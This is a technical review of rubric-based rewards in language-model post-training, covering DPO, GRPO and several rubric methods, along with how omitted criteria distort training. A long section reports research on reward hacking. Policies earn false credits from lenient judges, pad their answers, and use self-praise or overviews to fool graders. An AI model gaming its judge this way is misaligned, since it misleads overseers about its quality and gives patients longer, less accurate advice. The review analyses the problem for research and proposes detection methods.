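# Static and learned rubrics in preference-based post-training, and the problem of separately trained reward pipelines

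## How preferences and rubrics become a training reward

Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a language model that continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns that model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely. For a sum or a piece of code, a program can check the result and supply the reward. Developers need another source of reward for tasks like writing essays or giving medical advice, because no program can check whether an essay is good or whether advice suits the person asking.

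Rubrics are one such source. In education, a rubric is a scoring guide for graders. In language-model training, it is a list of written criteria, often weighted, that a second model applies to each answer. Some developers fix the list before training. Others train a model to write the lists, or revise the criteria during training. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, the model that writes a rubric the rubric writer (or generator), and the model that applies it the judge (or grader).

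### Learning from preferences

Before rubrics, the standard way to handle tasks without checkable answers was to collect preferences. An item of preference data holds a prompt, two answers to it, and a label for the better answer. Often the label does not come from a person. For *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) assembled pairs from several public datasets. In one, they took the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers as the preferred and rejected ones. In another, they preferred whichever answer passed a set of automatic checks. For science and medicine, existing reward models ranked the answers.

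*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the standard recipe. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example outputs. The developers then train a reward model on labellers' preferences, and finally run reinforcement learning against that reward model. A reward model of this kind reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. Its training usually follows the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the numbers to the labels:

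$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and an answer that leads by 2 points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. This procedure doesn't include the reasons for a preference. If labellers tend to like long answers, the score will rise with length, and nobody can tell this from the score alone.

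Developers can also skip the training and prompt a capable language model to rate an answer, say from 1 to 10, or to pick the better of two. This is a holistic judge, which assesses the answer as a whole, without a list of criteria. Holistic judges have known biases. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested several judges on pairs of similar answers, produced by calling GPT-3.5 twice on the same question, and found that most favoured whichever answer came first. It also found a bias toward longer answers, even when they are no clearer or more accurate. Below, "reward model" means anything that scores or ranks answers to guide the policy, whether a trained scalar model, a prompted judge, or a rubric writer paired with a judge.

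Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), one of two training algorithms that recur throughout this literature, trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It was introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the algebra behind it. The policy that best balances high reward against drift from a frozen reference model is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. Solving for $r$ expresses the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, so the Bradley–Terry loss can train the policy directly. The preference labels can come from a person or a rubric-based judge.

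Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a reinforcement-learning method. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, each answer receives a reward $R_j$, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each:

$$\hat A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this removes the need for a second network, which the older PPO algorithm uses to estimate expected reward. Because answers are compared only within their group, the policy learns nothing from the reward on a prompt if all sixteen answers get the same score.

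### One prompt through the pipeline

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a strong language model writes the rubrics before policy training begins. It receives a medical or scientific prompt with a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, each with a label such as "Essential" or "Optional". During training, the policy, a model with 7 billion parameters, samples 16 answers to the prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judges each answer against the criteria. In the version closest to a checklist, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into one reward per answer. GRPO then uses the rewards to update the policy, while the rubric for each prompt stays the same throughout training.

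The combining formula is a weighted sum. Write $w_j$ for the weight of criterion $j$, and let $c_j(x,y)$ be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. In the form that Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, used, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Some criteria have negative weights. These describe faults, so an answer that meets one loses points. The total is divided by the sum of the positive weights alone, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative ones scores 1.

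In an invented example of the arithmetic, the prompt is a question about how to store leftover cooked rice, the rubric has three criteria, and the policy has written two answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to refrigerate the rice soon after cooking | +5 | met | met |
| Gives a limit on how long it keeps | +3 | not met | met |
| Claims that reheating makes spoiled rice safe | −4 | not met | met |
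| Reward | | 5/8 = 0.625 | (5 + 3 − 4)/8 = 0.5 |

Answer B contains more correct advice but loses because of one dangerous sentence. This result depends on the weights, since B would score 0.75 and win if the penalty were −2 instead of −4. GRPO then amplifies the gap between the rewards. Their mean is 0.5625 and their population standard deviation is 0.0625, so A gets an advantage of +1 and B gets −1. In a group of two, a gap of 0.01 would produce the same advantages.

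A poorly chosen divisor can reverse the ranking. Suppose the dangerous claim has a weight of −10 and the divisor is the sum of all the weights, 5 + 3 − 10 = −2. Answer A then scores 5/−2 = −2.5 and answer B scores −2/−2 = +1, so the policy would learn to give the dangerous advice. Gunjal and colleagues also divide by the sum of all weights, but they phrase criteria about faults positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so no weight is negative. In the rice example, this turns the last criterion into a +4 that only A earns, and the rewards become 9/12 and 8/12. The order is the same as before. The GRPO advantages are also the same, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation cancels any shift or positive scaling applied to all the scores in the group.

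Scale matters when scores from different prompts are averaged. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, uses physician-written rubrics with points from −10 to +10, so an answer with serious faults can score below zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) keeps the negative scores of single conversations and clips only the final average to the range from 0 to 1. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) clips each answer's score before averaging. If two conversations score 0.6 and −0.4, clipping the average gives 0.1, while clipping each score gives 0.3. Clipping each score would do more harm in a training reward than in a benchmark, because a bad answer and a much worse one would both get zero.

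Some pipelines let the judge combine the criteria instead of using a formula. In what Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one overall rating from 1 to 10. This avoids the need to choose numerical weights, but it also hides how much each criterion counted.

### Judging one answer or comparing two

The weighted sum is used with judges that score one answer at a time. The scores can feed GRPO directly or be turned into preference pairs. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) turns them into pairs. A language model writes a checklist for each instruction, and a judge rates each answer on every item from 0 to 100, averaged over 25 samples to reduce noise. If an item concerns something a program can count, such as how often a letter occurs, the average also includes the result of a small verification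 program. The answer with the higher weighted average becomes "preferred" and the other answer to the same prompt becomes "rejected". Only the 40% of pairs whose answers differ most on at least one item are used for DPO.

Other judges compare two answers side by side, using the rubric, and pick the better one. OpenRubrics works this way, as does Rubric-ARM, introduced in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The paper formally defines a rubric as a set of criteria, with no weights. The judge explains in writing how the answers fare on each criterion, then picks one, deciding for itself how much each criterion counts.

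Comparison suits preference data well because the judge's output has the same form as the label, which makes it easy to count how often the two agree. A judge that scores single answers can be tested only indirectly, by checking whether it gives the preferred answer the higher score. However, the order of the answers can affect the result of a comparison, and a win doesn't show how good an answer is, since the better of two terrible answers still wins.

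To account for the effect of answer order, Xu and colleagues have the judge compare each pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. For DPO, they keep only the pairs on which both verdicts agree. Online reinforcement learning requires a number for each answer, so the policy first generates one reference answer by always choosing the most probable next token. The judge then compares each sampled answer with this reference in both orders. The reward is the fraction of these two comparisons that the sampled answer wins, so it is 0, ½ or 1.

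### From fixed principles to prompt-specific rubrics

Training a model against written criteria goes back at least to Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*. They wrote 16 principles about harmlessness, in what they describe as a fairly ad hoc way. For each pair of answers to a provocative prompt, they drew one principle at random and asked a language model which answer fitted it better. This gave 182,831 comparisons without any human label for harm. They used these, together with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, to train an ordinary scalar preference model, which supplied the reward. The principles therefore influenced the policy only indirectly, through the preference model. The same 16 principles also applied to every prompt, whatever its subject.

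The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes explicit criteria as serving mostly for evaluation up to 2023 and beginning to guide training in 2023 to 2024. In 2025 the criteria became specific to the prompt. The checklist method and Rubrics as Rewards, which both appeared that July, had a language model write a separate list for each prompt, so a single training run could use thousands of different rubrics. In October, OpenRubrics introduced a model trained to write rubrics from preference data. OnlineRubrics (Rezaei and colleagues), released the same month, adds criteria while the policy trains.

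In the abstract of their February 2026 paper, Xu and colleagues contrasted Rubric-ARM with earlier work that relied on "static rubrics or disjoint training pipelines". "Static" has two meanings in this literature. Xu and colleagues criticise earlier methods for freezing the models that write and apply the rubrics, so that neither adapts to the preference data. Rezaei and colleagues call a rubric static if its criteria stay the same throughout policy training. Rubric-ARM is also static in this second sense, because its writer learns from preference data but stops learning before it supplies rubrics for the policy.

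### Three questions behind "static versus learned"

Methods differ in who writes the rubric (people, a language model, or both) and in whether the criteria change during policy training in response to the policy's answers. When a model writes the rubric, methods also differ in whether its weights were trained for that task. These differences are independent. A developer can train a rubric writer and then freeze it, and an off-the-shelf model with no training in rubric writing can still produce new criteria at every step.

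| Method | Who writes the rubric | Writer trained for the task | Criteria change during policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues | people | no writer model | no |
| Rubrics as Rewards, Gunjal and colleagues | language model | no | no |
| OpenRubrics, Liu and colleagues | language model | yes | no |
| Rubric-ARM, Xu and colleagues | language model | yes, together with the judge | no |
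| OnlineRubrics, Rezaei and colleagues | people at first, then a language model adds to the list | no | yes |
| EvoLM | language model | yes | yes |

EvoLM, in the last row, is an example from *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026). It builds preference pairs from the policy's own outputs and adjusts its rubrics so that a frozen judge using them separates the preferred answer from the other by a wider margin. As the policy improves, the pairs change, and the rubrics change with them.

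The exact wording of the criteria can vary between draws even in some methods marked "no" in the last column. Constitutional AI draws a principle at random for each comparison, and Rubric-ARM samples a rubric from its writer. These methods differ from an online rubric because the policy's behaviour doesn't influence the draw.

Even specialists confuse these distinctions. *The Rules of the Game*, a May 2026 survey by Liu, Jin and colleagues, marks Rubric-ARM as "online" alongside OnlineRubrics, although Rubric-ARM's writer does not change once policy training begins. Xu and colleagues cite OnlineRubrics as a case in which the writer and judge are learned components trained independently, but OnlineRubrics trains neither. It uses OpenAI's o3-mini to propose new criteria and GPT-4.1-mini to grade. The confusion matters because training the writer and changing the criteria during policy training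 are separate choices, and evidence that one helps is not evidence that the other does.

### Two places where a pipeline can come apart

"Disjoint" is similarly ambiguous, because training can be separate at two points in a rubric pipeline. One is between the rubric writer and the judge. In OpenRubrics, the writer learns by SFT to reproduce a set of filtered rubrics, and the judge learns by SFT to reproduce preference verdicts given those rubrics. Each model has its own loss, which doesn't depend on how well the other performs. Xu and colleagues use "disjoint" to mean this separation. Rubric-ARM removes it by training the two models in turns on a shared reward, which is 1 when the judge's verdict matches the preference label and 0 otherwise.

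The reward model, including its rubric writer and judge, is also trained separately from the policy. It learns from a fixed set of answers. As the policy trains against it, the policy gradually starts to write answers unlike any in that set, and nobody has checked the reward model's judgments on them. Training the writer and judge together doesn't solve this problem. OnlineRubrics addresses it by comparing the current policy's answers with those of an earlier or reference version and turning the differences into new criteria.

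In 2022, Bai and colleagues generated the answer pairs for their preference model with the same model they later used as the starting point for reinforcement learning. They suspected this would help because the policy's answers would resemble the ones the preference model had learned from, at least early in training.

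## What fixed rubrics achieve and how they fail under training

The main attraction of a fixed rubric is that people can read it before training starts. A physician can check the criteria for a medical question and correct any that are wrong, which isn't possible with the weights of a scalar reward model. When an answer gets a low reward, the verdicts on each criterion show where it lost points. Other teams can also reuse a fixed rubric. Gunjal and colleagues released their rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, so anyone can train another policy on the same criteria or grade the same answers with a different judge.

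A fixed rubric also keeps rewards comparable throughout training, as long as the judge stays the same too. A reward of 0.6 late in training then means what it meant at the start. If the criteria change during training, a falling reward could mean worse answers or a stricter rubric.

### Gains over judges without a rubric

One medical prompt in Rubrics as Rewards asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis should receive in the first four hours. GPT-4o wrote the rubric from a reference answer. An answer earns 5 points for applying the right formula, which gives 780 mEq, another 5 for recommending only about 150 mEq in those four hours, and 4 for explaining why doctors correct the acidosis only partly at first. Without the rubric, a judge would have to supply these medical details itself.

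Gunjal and colleagues compared policies trained on such rubrics with several alternatives, all starting from Qwen2.5-7B. One baseline used a judge's holistic rating as the reward, another also showed the judge the reference answer, and a third applied the same four generic criteria, such as being correct and concise, to every prompt. In the best version, the judge reads the prompt's own rubric and returns one overall rating. This version beat the first baseline by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The generic criteria did worse than the prompt-specific ones.

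The apparent advantage of rubrics depends on the baseline. In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. The policy trained on plain ratings scored 23.9%. Showing the judge the reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and using rubrics written without the reference answer gave 32.0%. Rubrics written from the reference answer gave 35.9%, close to the 34.8% for physicians' rubrics. A developer who has good reference answers can therefore get much of the gain without a rubric, and turning those answers into criteria adds about 4 points. The weakest rubric version beat rating against a reference by only 0.3 points, and the scores are reported without error bars, although Gunjal and colleagues describe even this version as significantly better.

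The headline HealthBench result could also be inflated, because GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the benchmark grader. A policy that learned to exploit the judge's mistakes during training would have scored well on the benchmark too. GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem, because each question has one correct option, but the gain there was much smaller.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* tested the checklist method, which it calls reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), in a closer comparison. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For one baseline, the same 72-billion-parameter judge model scored the answers in the same way but without a checklist. For two others, the trained reward models Skywork and ArmoRM chose the preferred answers.

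| Source of the preference labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| RLCF | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether answers obey explicit constraints, while AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the policy's answer to another model's. RLCF was the only method that improved on all five, and it beat the judge without a checklist by 3.4 to 8 points on each. The paper's title overstates this result, because training with Skywork produced a policy that scored much higher than RLCF's on AlpacaEval and slightly higher on Arena-Hard. The gain on IFEval is also small,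 and the developers note that scores on it varied noticeably between trained models.

To write the checklists, the developers had four smaller models answer each instruction, then asked the 72-billion-parameter model to list the ways such answers could fail. Checklists written from the instruction alone led to a FollowBench score of 72.8 instead of 75.3, and an IFEval average slightly below the starting model's. Real answers therefore improve a fixed checklist, but they are collected before training.

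RLCF also gives a reason not to judge a reward model by its agreement with preference labels. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, Skywork scored higher than the checklists on difficult chats (89.9% to 80.7%) and on reasoning (98.1% to 88.5%). Yet training with Skywork produced a policy that followed constraints less well than training with the checklists did.

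Human-written rubrics show a similar advantage over holistic judges. Rezaei and colleagues trained one policy on fixed human-written rubrics and another on a judge's overall scores, and the rubric-trained policy did better on all nine measures. But the two runs used different judge models, so the rubrics may not account for the whole difference.

### Criteria that the rubric leaves out

In early RLCF experiments, some policies wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, which the developers took as a sign of reward hacking. They added an item to every checklist, with the highest possible weight, that requires an answer to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and to suit the context. The individual checklists had not included this requirement, presumably because ordinary answers meet it anyway.

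Rezaei and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about how to test for carbon dioxide in a reaction. The rubric's only criterion, worth 9 points, is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers say to bubble the gas through limewater, which turns milky as calcium carbonate forms. The first adds that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. The second adds that calcium carbonate is slightly soluble in acidic conditions, which is true but doesn't help the user. Rezaei and colleagues consider the first answer better, but both get 9 out of 9. GRPO gives them the same advantage, so it reinforces the digression as strongly as the remark about specificity.

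Their Proposition 1 limits how far missing criteria can push training off course. Suppose that the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum over a complete set of criteria. The rubric contains some of them, the set $E$, and omits the others, the set $I$. With $w_j$ and $c_j$ defined as before, the true reward $U$ and the rubric's reward $R$ are

$$U = \sum_{j\in E} w_j c_j + \sum_{j\in I} w_j c_j, \qquad R = \sum_{j\in E} w_j c_j$$

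The true reward $U$ and the rubric's reward $R$ differ by $D = U - R$, the sum over the missing criteria. Reinforcement learning moves the policy's weights $\theta$ along the gradient of the expected reward, the direction in which it rises fastest. For the rubric's reward, this gradient is $g_R = \mathbb{E}[s\,R]$, where $s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction that makes answer $y$ more likely. For the true reward, it is $g_U = \mathbb{E}[s\,U]$, so the error in the rubric's gradient is $g_U - g_R = \mathbb{E}[s\,D]$.

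The average of $s$ is zero, because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1 and raising some must lower others. Subtracting the mean of $D$ therefore changes nothing, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\|g_U - g_R\|_2 = \big\|\mathbb{E}\big[s\,(D - \mathbb{E}[D])\big]\big\|_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2}\;\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(D)}$$

Every $c_j$ is 0 or 1, so $D$ can never exceed the total weight of the missing criteria, counting penalties as positive. Its standard deviation can't exceed that total either, which leads to the proposition:

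$$\|g_U - g_R\|_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2}\;\sum_{j\in I} |w_j|$$

In this last step, the published proof uses equals signs where only "less than or equal" holds, but the result is still correct. If the limewater rubric is missing only a 3-point penalty for irrelevant detail, the sum is 3, and adding the penalty brings it to zero.

The variance in the middle step is more informative than the final bound. A missing criterion that every answer meets adds its full weight to the bound but causes no error, because it doesn't separate one answer from another. Leaving out a criterion against self-praise, for example, changes nothing while no answer contains any, but it can start to matter later in training. Rezaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies learned to praise themselves, with phrases like "The following advice is the most relevant", and fooled the judge.

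Lowering an upper bound doesn't necessarily lower the error. Suppose a rubric omits a 3-point reward for an extra detail and a 3-point penalty for excessive length, and every answer with the detail is also too long. The two omissions cancel, and the gradient is exactly right. Adding only the reward cuts the missing weight from 6 to 3 but introduces an error.

Added criteria can also be wrong. The proof assumes that everything in the rubric belongs to the true set, with the right weight, and that the judge grades it correctly. A mistaken criterion of weight $v$ adds $|v|$ to the bound instead of reducing it. This could easily happen in the limewater example, where Rezaei and colleagues treat the remark that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide as a good feature missing from the rubric. Sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion that rewards the remark would teach the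 policy a mistake.

The proposition also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. This division magnifies even tiny gaps between answers, so a small missing weight can cause a large error in a GRPO update. Even an exact gradient on the training prompts doesn't guarantee a better policy on other prompts. Rezaei and colleagues present the result only as motivation for OnlineRubrics.

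### Credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet

Judges make mistakes even when the rubric is complete, and a policy can learn to exploit them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much this happens in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a machine-generated collection, and stayed fixed during training. In each domain, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping the other training settings identical.

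A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were never used as a reward. On answers from the starting model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria in medicine and 75.8% in science, while the strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both. The weak judge was also too lenient. In science, it marked 19.8% of all criteria as met when the panel's majority marked them as unmet, and made the opposite error on only 4.4%.

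Mahmoud and colleagues then asked what share of the policy's new successes were false. They compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart on 300 test prompts per domain. For criterion $k$ of prompt $i$, let $N_{i,k}$ be 1 if the training judge credits it at the current checkpoint but did not at the previous one. Let $J_{i,k}$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}$$

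If the judge newly credits three criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one weighted 5, the rate is 5/10, or 50%.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The strong judge's rate can be this high even though it agrees with the panel 92% of the time, because most criteria don't change from one checkpoint to the next. There are few genuine new successes, so a judge that wrongly credits only 5% of all criteria can still be wrong about a fifth of the new successes it credits.

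A rising rate doesn't by itself prove that exploitation is growing, because the rate also rises if the judge makes the same number of errors at each checkpoint while genuine improvements become rarer. The rewards are stronger evidence, since the weak judge's reward kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. Training with the weak judge did improve the medical policy at first. By the panel's grading, the policy rose from 0.246 to 0.379 at step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450.

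Scores on HealthBench followed a similar pattern. With GPT-4.1 grading 1,000 conversations, the weak-judge policy rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this fall as a loss of 25% of the gain, but the figure calculated from their checkpoint scores is 19%. The strong-judge policy reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316.

Each configuration ran with a single training seed, so chance could account for some of the difference between the judges. Chance is a less likely explanation for the weak judge's failure, which appeared in both domains and, in medicine, also with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Those policies started near the same 39% and climbed by about 25 points, although the larger policies earned higher scores from the panel.

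The reference judges are also language models, so Mahmoud and colleagues checked them against about 3,200 pass-or-fail verdicts by human experts in each domain. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on passes and on fails and has a maximum of 100. The panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3, and the weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong training judge was about as accurate as the panel, at 80.2 and 80.1. Unanimous panel verdicts scored about the same, at 80.5 and 80.3. So when the panel rejects a criterion that the strong judge credited, the panel may be wrong, and the 15–28% may include many correct credits. The evidence against the weak judge is firmer because that judge agrees less with both the panel and the experts.

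The judges' mistakes followed regular patterns. GPT-5.4 described the cause of each of 53,447 false credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit when the answer met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge credited a claim that the answer only implied, or one that lacked the required reason or qualification. In the other 29.4%, it accepted a related idea, or a mention of the right topic, in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

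Better-written criteria could prevent some of these errors. One criterion in the bicarbonate rubric requires the answer to use the patient's weight, pH, PCO2 and HCO3 values, but the judge gives a single verdict on all four. Splitting it into four criteria would prevent an answer that uses only two of the values from earning full credit. RLCF's items are meant to cover one aspect each, partly to make checking easier. Splitting doesn't help when a judge accepts the right topic in place of the right claim.

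### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper check, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubrics. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric $C$ into the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each prompt. They then compute the average log-probability per token, $\ell$, of each answer under the same policy, once with the rubric in the instructions and once without it:

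$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\ell(y\mid x) - \ell(y\mid x, C)\big], \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x, C)$$

The gap is normally negative because these answers are more probable with the rubric present. It moves toward zero as the policy learns to write from the prompt alone what it would write with the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training reward under the weak judge peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no signal to stop earlier. Using the gap to choose a checkpoint had a modest practical benefit. Across the three policy sizes in medicine, the checkpoint with the highest training reward lost 0.45% to 1.81% on the panel's score, compared with at most 0.13% for the checkpoint at the gap's peak.

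The gap would be misleading if the answers written with the rubric got worse during training, because the two conditions could then converge on bad answers. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this with the panel in both weak-judge runs and found that those answers stayed good. In the same check, the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the rubric in its instructions, while the trained policy never scored above 0.38 without it. Part of the reason is that many rubrics contain the answer, such as the bicarbonate rubric, which states the dose.

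Longer answers don't explain the result either. Medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak judge and 2.8 times with the strong one, yet the gap stopped closing only under the weak judge.

The gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself, because the policy is compared only with answers written to satisfy that rubric. With the strong judge in medicine, the gap kept closing even though the answers had become worse by another measure.

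### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the starting model's answers on 500 prompts. The three frontier models judged each pair with and without the prompt's rubric. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't.

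The judges without the rubric also rated several qualities from 1 to 7. After training, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The overall rating dropped from 4.91 to 3.89. Each of the three models rated completeness higher and these other qualities lower.

Training with a stronger judge reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. In a separate comparison of all four runs, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even the science policy trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting model when the evaluating judges had no rubric.

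The judges without a rubric still had criteria. Their instructions were to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer the trained policy had learned to write. With a more neutral prompt, the judges might have preferred the starting model less strongly.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for an explanation in the rubrics' content. They used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight. More than half of that came from criteria that require a specific statement, and the rest from lists of items, mentions of a topic, safety disclaimers and style. Criteria that require the absence of errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing the facts a good answer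 contains is easier than foreseeing every way an answer could mislead or ramble.

The policy improved on the criteria that carried the most weight. The share of presence criteria it met rose from 27.6% before training to 42.5% afterwards, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose the most of any category, from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the safety rating given without the rubric fell slightly. A policy can advise seeing a doctor in almost any answer without making the rest of the answer safer.

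Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. To test whether longer answers met more presence criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues compared only answers to the same prompt at different checkpoints, since difficult prompts tend to have both lower rubric scores and more errors. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was not related to the number of criteria met (−0.01). This suggests that answers with more of the rewarded content contained more mistakes mainly because they contained more claims, though the reason may matter little to a patient who acts on a false claim.

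These correlations come from a single training run and don't show that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the longer, less accurate answers. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing this directly as a next step, by training otherwise identical policies on rubrics that give more weight to absence criteria.

An earlier experiment came close to such a test and showed no benefit. Gunjal and colleagues removed the "pitfall" criteria from their rubrics, and the policy's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that the model that wrote the criteria couldn't predict the policy's typical mistakes. The instructions for writing medical rubrics may also explain the result. They told the model to begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and a "Does not mention" pitfall encourages the policy to add content, just as a presence criterion does.

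### Rubrics written by people

Mahmoud and colleagues trained all their policies on machine-written rubrics, so the imbalance might come from the model that wrote them. HealthBench allows a partial check because physicians wrote its criteria. Presence criteria carry 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench, and absence criteria carry 22.5%. Physicians also mostly reward what an answer includes, but they give errors and unwanted content more than twice the share of weight that the machine-written rubrics do.

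Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their comparison on HealthBench prompts with the same medical policy. The table gives ratings from judges who had no rubric, before and after training.

| Quality (1 to 7) | Prompts with machine-written rubrics | HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
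| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

The changes go in nearly the same directions but are smaller, and the overall rating falls by only 0.24 points. Judges with and without the rubric also disagree less often. In cases with a clear winner, most judges with the rubric chose the trained policy while most without it chose the starting model 33.0% of the time on HealthBench, compared with 70.4% on the prompts with machine-written rubrics.

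The better balance of the physicians' criteria may explain part of this, but the policy also never trained on those criteria, so it couldn't learn their particular gaps. Its answers to HealthBench prompts were also shorter, about 3,400 characters after training instead of 5,800, which left less room for padding and false claims. The comparison shows that physicians' rubrics can also favour a policy that judges rate lower when they have no rubric, but not how a policy would behave after training on those rubrics.

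Rezaei and colleagues did train on human-written rubrics, and their results may show the same problem. They noted that their initial rubrics covered desired qualities more than undesired ones. Training on these fixed rubrics raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval from 30.0% to 46.4%, but after correction for answer length, the rate went from 28.2% to 28.0%. The gain therefore depended on longer answers, although they did not test whether those answers contained more errors. RLCF's gain on AlpacaEval was smaller, but part of it remained after the same correction, with a rise from 36.2% to 37.1%.

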